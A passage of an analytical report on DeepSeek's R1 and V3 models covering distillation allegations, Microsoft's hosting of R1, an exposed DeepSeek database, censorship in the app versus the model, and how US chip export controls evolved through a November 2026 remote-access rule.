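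DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. Even at 10,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens, or about a hundredth of a percent of the 14.8 trillion used in V3's main training. But a small amount of data can matter much more in later stages of training. DeepSeek began turning the base model into R1 with only thousands of examples, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could be useful for a similar job.

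Just Security, a publication on law and security policy, concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of later models' abilities, but distillation does not explain how DeepSeek trained V3 in so few chip hours. The number of hours per trillion tokens depends on the model's design and how efficiently the chips run, not on what the text says. Training on good answers from another company's model could only have made V3 or R1 more capable for the same amount of computing.

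### Microsoft hosts the suspect

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its researchers had warned about the data. The week Bloomberg reported the investigation, Microsoft nevertheless released R1 on Azure AI Foundry, its cloud catalog of models, and on GitHub, its site for programmers. It also planned to put small distilled versions on Windows laptops. Asha Sharma, a Microsoft vice president, told customers that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", meaning testers had tried to make it misbehave.

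The Verge's *Inside Microsoft’s quick embrace of DeepSeek* traced Microsoft's speed in adopting DeepSeek to its leadership. In the article, Warren cited a December 12, 2024 podcast on which Satya Nadella called distillation "impossible to control" and joked that it was "kind of like piracy". According to Warren, Microsoft was considering adding R1 to some of its business tools, where a cheaper model would help it sell AI at a lower price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1.

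Microsoft's decision to host R1 did not clear DeepSeek, because Microsoft earns money from its cloud service whichever model a customer picks and could run the published parameters without buying anything from DeepSeek. But it evidently didn't think the suspicion serious enough to keep R1 out of its catalog during the investigation. Warren thought Microsoft was having its cake and eating it too, which seems right.

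### The open database

Anyone who used R1 through Microsoft sent their questions to Microsoft's computers, but people who used DeepSeek's own service had to trust DeepSeek with their questions. In the same week, the cloud security firm Wiz gave them good reason not to trust the company.

Wiz's researchers took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database on the open internet that required no password or other authentication. Emma Roth reported in *DeepSeek database left user data, chat histories exposed for anyone to see* that it held more than a million log lines, including users' chat histories, system logs and API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's program to the service. Wiz warned that an intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps reached other DeepSeek systems. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company.

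Nobody could say whether anyone else had got in first, but the researchers told Wired that it "wouldn't be surprising", given how easy the database was to find. Roth's article gives no number of people affected, and the million log lines can't be treated as a count of users or conversations, since a single request can produce several lines.

Roth added that, according to Wiz, DeepSeek's systems resembled OpenAI's "down to details like the format of the API keys", and then reminded readers of the copying accusation. The resemblance has little to do with that accusation. A company can imitate a popular interface to make it easy for customers to switch, without training on any of its rival's answers.

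### Privacy rules and device bans

Governments acted on broader grounds than the Wiz finding. The Verge had warned in its explainer that the app sent user data to servers in China, and in February 2025 Dominic Preston covered the official responses in short posts. Italy blocked the app over data protection. In South Korea it disappeared from local app stores after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not complied with the country's data protection laws. Preston's headline was "South Korea blocks DeepSeek", but people there could still use the web version, and the app was to return once it complied.

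Other governments were more worried about protecting their own secrets. Australia, Italy, South Korea and Texas had already barred DeepSeek from government devices when members of both parties in Congress proposed a similar federal ban. The US Navy and NASA had also blocked it internally by then. Preston compared the bill to early moves against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

A device ban is a precaution, so a government can reasonably adopt one without proof that anyone has misused the data. South Korea had stronger grounds for its action, because DeepSeek had admitted the failing. Neither kind of measure has much bearing on the downloadable model, because an office that runs R1 on its own computers, with no connection to DeepSeek, sends no data to China.

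### Censorship in the app and in the model

The explainer reported that DeepSeek's app blocked discussion of Taiwan's democracy and of Tiananmen, where the Chinese army crushed protests in 1989. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report on the rules behind this, which require Chinese AI startups to submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. OpenAI repeated the point about Taiwan and Tiananmen in its 2026 memo.

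The app's behavior alone does not show whether the censorship comes from a filter or from the model itself, and The Verge did not go into this. A filter runs on the company's servers, where it checks questions and answers and blocks forbidden ones, so downloaded copies of the model do not include it. If the company instead trains the model to refuse or to give the official line, every copy will do so, including Microsoft's.

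DeepSeek's published method could train a model to refuse requests. Guo and colleagues collected 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under a set of guidelines, and trained a second model to tell them apart. Its output then formed part of the reward in the last stage of R1's training. If guidelines like these count criticism of the party as unsafe, the model learns to avoid it just as it learns to avoid explaining how to make explosives. DeepSeek also runs a separate "risk control system" around the model. It rated R1's general resistance to misuse as moderate without that system, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better with it.

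If R1 runs on a private computer and freely answers the questions that the app blocks, the app's filter was responsible. If it still refuses, the refusal is in the model's parameters. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, which it trained without the safety rewards. If R1-Zero answers questions that R1 refuses, that would suggest the refusals came from R1's later training.

Some of the DeepSeek prompts Anthropic described in its accusation asked Claude for harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If that guess is right, DeepSeek was using an American model to build political censorship into the parameters of its own.

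## Did DeepSeek show that US chip controls had failed?

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The two models therefore exposed a gap in the first US controls, but they were a poor test of the stricter ones that followed. Chinese developers narrowed the US lead during 2026, partly by using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Some now expect delays because the US government has moved to cut off that access.

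### The year of the H800

The US government began its broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has expanded them "in fits and starts" since, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The first rule covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100, Nvidia's best chip, but had slower connections to other chips, so the rule didn't cover it.

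In October 2023 the government stopped looking at connection speed and relied mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 times 8). The limit was 4,800. An H800 has about the same TPP as an H100, and its slower connections to other chips no longer exempted it from the controls.

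The date of the H800 ban caused some confusion in the coverage. On the day of the market fall, more than a year after the ban, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that H800s "are not banned in China". The Verge wrote in its explainer that the controls "began in earnest in October 2023". That is imprecise, because China had lost legal access to the A100 and H100 a year earlier, but it is the right date for judging DeepSeek because the H800 was banned then. The company trained V3 in late 2024, when H800s bought before the ban still had years of use left.

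### Did the controls backfire?

The explainer reported several opinions of the controls, the boldest being that "instead of slowing China down, they forced innovation". It attributed this only to unnamed "others", but the argument was common that week. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress, because Chinese engineers were learning to do more with less.

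This argument is partly right, because at least one of DeepSeek's savings came from working around the H800's slow connections. But any company that pays for computing would want the other savings, and American developers were using some of the same methods. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the controls were the main reason DeepSeek innovated and credited talented engineers instead.

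DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge, as Huw Roberts noted in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. Liang evidently didn't think the controls had left DeepSeek better off than it would have been with all the chips it wanted, which would have to be true for them to have backfired.

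Efficiency also doesn't cancel an advantage in chips. Suppose one company has 50,000 chips, its rival has a million, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do. They now have the equivalent of 100,000 and two million chips, so the ratio is still 20 to 1. DeepSeek published its methods, and RUSI expected Western companies to adopt them and run them on more hardware. Amodei, like von Werra, expected companies to put every saving into better models.

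The explainer's more cautious sources, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Oxford doctoral candidate Sihao Huang, said the controls had not yet had their full effect. This view fits the dates best, but it is hard to disprove, since a defender of the controls can always say they need more time, and it carries little weight without a forecast. Amodei forecast that the difference in computing power between American and Chinese companies would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centers.

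Miles Brundage went further, telling The Verge that effective controls were "more important than ever" because reasoning models need so many GPUs to run. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan agreed that the need for GPUs was a bottleneck and thought it would keep Chinese companies from offering their services worldwide. Atalan still wanted narrower, better-enforced controls, because broad ones "cannot kill innovation".

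Because R1 is an open-weight model, Microsoft could serve it to customers from its own data centers. A shortage of chips in Hangzhou therefore limited DeepSeek's business more than it limited the spread of R1.

David Sacks had posted that R1 vindicated the president's decision to rescind a Biden executive order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The reply on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* was that DeepSeek had succeeded by "hyper-optimizing" GPUs that America was letting Nvidia sell to China, not because China lacked regulations. The H800 evidence supports the claim about GPUs, and China's censorship rules show that it did regulate its AI companies. Neither point settles Sacks's complaint, which was that the Biden order had slowed American companies.

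### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

All this assumes that DeepSeek was honest about its hardware. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI suggested in the explainer that the company might be unable to talk openly about its GPUs because of the sanctions. The Verge responded that, based on "napkin math", DeepSeek appeared to be telling the truth, but it didn't show the math. Nvidia described the computing behind DeepSeek's work as "fully export control compliant", but it sold the chips and so had a strong interest in saying this.

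The numbers in circulation measure different things:

| Chips | Number | Basis | Could Nvidia legally sell them to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | A 2022 post on WeChat, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer | Until later that year |
| H800, used to train V3 | 2,048 | DeepSeek's technical report | Until October 2023 |
| H100, H800 and H20 combined | 50,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate | H100: no. H800: until October 2023. H20: still legal in January 2025 |

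The 50,000 figure spread in a misleading form. Amodei had said in interviews that DeepSeek owned 50,000 H100s, which would have meant large-scale smuggling. He corrected this in the essay, explaining that the estimate covered a mix of chips from the same Nvidia generation. Only the H100s among them must have been smuggled. Amodei also acknowledged that nobody outside the company could be certain of the total.

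If the estimate is right, DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as a major American developer. That would make R1 less surprising and weaken the claim that scarcity had produced it. Amodei put the cost of the chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, a million chips would cost $20 billion, and Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide even $10 billion. In this view, the controls were meant to keep out millions of chips, not a few tens of thousands. Amodei thought companies would need millions by 2026 or 2027 to build AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything.

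Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, but also that its mixed collection of chips showed the controls were "actually working". This weakens his case, because if DeepSeek was hardly constrained, the controls had not yet achieved much. The mixture does show that DeepSeek couldn't simply buy the best chips, which is a smaller success. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, and had called for stronger controls a few weeks before R1's release.

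Gregory Allen, of the same think tank as Atalan, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the innovation was real but the timing of the release was political, because China badly wanted to show that the controls were "futile or counterproductive". He compared the release to that of a phone by Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, during talks about the controls in 2023. Even if Allen was right about the motive, that wouldn't change how well R1 performed or settle whether the controls worked.

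### A Sputnik moment?

On January 26, 2025, the day before Nvidia's share price fell, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch persuaded many Americans that they were losing to a rival they had thought was behind, and the US government founded NASA the next year.

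Hetzner (2025) argued for the Sputnik comparison in Fortune's *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*, arguing that R1 had destroyed the myth that Chinese companies could only copy, and that China might even be about to overtake the United States. The second claim went well beyond the evidence, since R1 had not clearly beaten even o1. But experts were surprised too. Heim said that no Chinese company had come so close so quickly before, and that he used to believe nobody could catch OpenAI.

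Andreessen was not neutral. He had advised Trump on technology policy and had warned that too much US regulation would let China get ahead.

Roberts objected that a real Sputnik moment would require China to surpass the United States, which DeepSeek had not done. He could imagine China doing so in two ways. Chinese companies might put cheap models to work across the economy faster than American companies did, and the gap would become obvious only slowly. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with another approach, such as brain-inspired AI, while American companies were spending everything on larger models.

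Atalan pointed to a different flaw in the Sputnik analogy. The Soviets built Sputnik largely without American help, whereas DeepSeek needed American chips and drew on published American research. DeepSeek also gave its model away, which the Soviet Union did not do with its rockets. Atalan concluded that R1 was not a Sputnik moment "yet".

Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, a column for the Observer, thought the Sputnik comparison revealed more about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. He argued that the same model from an American university would have won praise without causing a global panic. Malik cited an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which DeepSeek's chatbot made false claims 30 percent of the time and gave no answer 53 percent of the time. The averages for ten leading chatbots were 40 and 22 percent. DeepSeek made fewer false claims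 only because it answered less often. When it answered, it was wrong about 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the others.

The Verge did not take a single view of the AI race between the US and China. On *Decoder*, Nilay Patel spoke of "a new phase of the AI arms race" and an escalating front in US-China relations. The Verge's explainer called DeepSeek "a clear shot across the US's bow by China", but concluded that the race for AGI was "largely imaginary".

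Countries can race toward something that may never exist, and governments were already acting as if the race were real. By November 2026 the US Commerce Department was announcing new chip rules under the heading "American Super Intelligence Technology". "Arms race" describes this behavior reasonably well, but it fits the research less well because much of what DeepSeek learned was available to its American rivals within days.

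### The controls loosen and the gap narrows

Events after January 2025 did not cleanly test strict controls, because the US government kept changing them. The H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, was better suited to running models for users than to training them. Amodei wanted it banned, and Brundage's argument about inference also supports a ban. The Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, but by August it had agreed to grant licenses in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip at least as powerful as the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share. The Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026.

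In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without importing any.

Over the following year Chinese models came closer to American ones on general tests. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that the performance gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, then fell to 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but later that month a Korean report, 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026),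 gave similar results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI fourth in the world, three points behind the best American one.

Models with similar overall scores can still differ widely on hard tasks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported on a British and American study from July 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. Yet by October, according to 박, DeepSeek ranked second overall in a different cybersecurity evaluation. The size of the gap depends a good deal on the model and the test.

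Estimates of the gap in months vary less. In January 2025, Amodei judged that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Stenlund's Swedish report *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* (2026) put Chinese developers four months behind in July 2026. In October, DeepSeek's own researchers estimated the gap at three to six months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

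Amodei had called early 2025 a temporary "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models cheaply, and had expected it to pass quickly. But on these measures, Chinese developers kept up for at least another 20 months. The controls could still be useful, because the companies had not relied on Chinese resources alone. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

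The same problem arises with V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026. High scores would point to poor enforcement if the model was trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips, but they would be much better evidence that the controls had failed if it was trained entirely on Chinese chips.

### The rule of November 2026

On November 19, 2026, a new rule took effect to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls through foreign data centers. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said the rule would bring remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. A supplier now needs a license to provide advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will give companies based in China or certain other countries more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing. Linked data centers count as one. The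 rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3, with 2,048 H800s, would have been about 2.7 times the limit. The job that turned V3's base model into R1 ran on 512 H800s, or about 8 million TPP, and would have been under the limit if the data center had no other Chinese customers. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough computing power to train a strong base model, but can still allow the smaller training step that produced R1 and led to the panic in January 2025.

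Reports of delays soon followed. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Zhipu (Z.AI) had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' better defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which usually puts out a major release every six months, expected to need a year or more if it lost its overseas computing entirely. The News International reported that Moonshot had also canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center.

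These reports support Heim and Huang, who thought the controls would take time to work, and Amodei, who thought closing loopholes would make them work better. But the support is thin. Zhipu was behind schedule before the rule could have had much effect, and Moonshot's delay is a forecast. The longest estimate of a future gap concerns distillation rather than chips. DeepSeek's researchers thought their lag could grow to nine months if they lost all access to distillation. Ahmed (2026) gave the same figure in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, possibly from the same source.

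Zhipu's response also offers some support for the explainer's unnamed critics, who said the controls would encourage efficiency. While GLM-5.5 was on hold, the company released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Data centers that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, so any effect on finished models should become clearer later that year.
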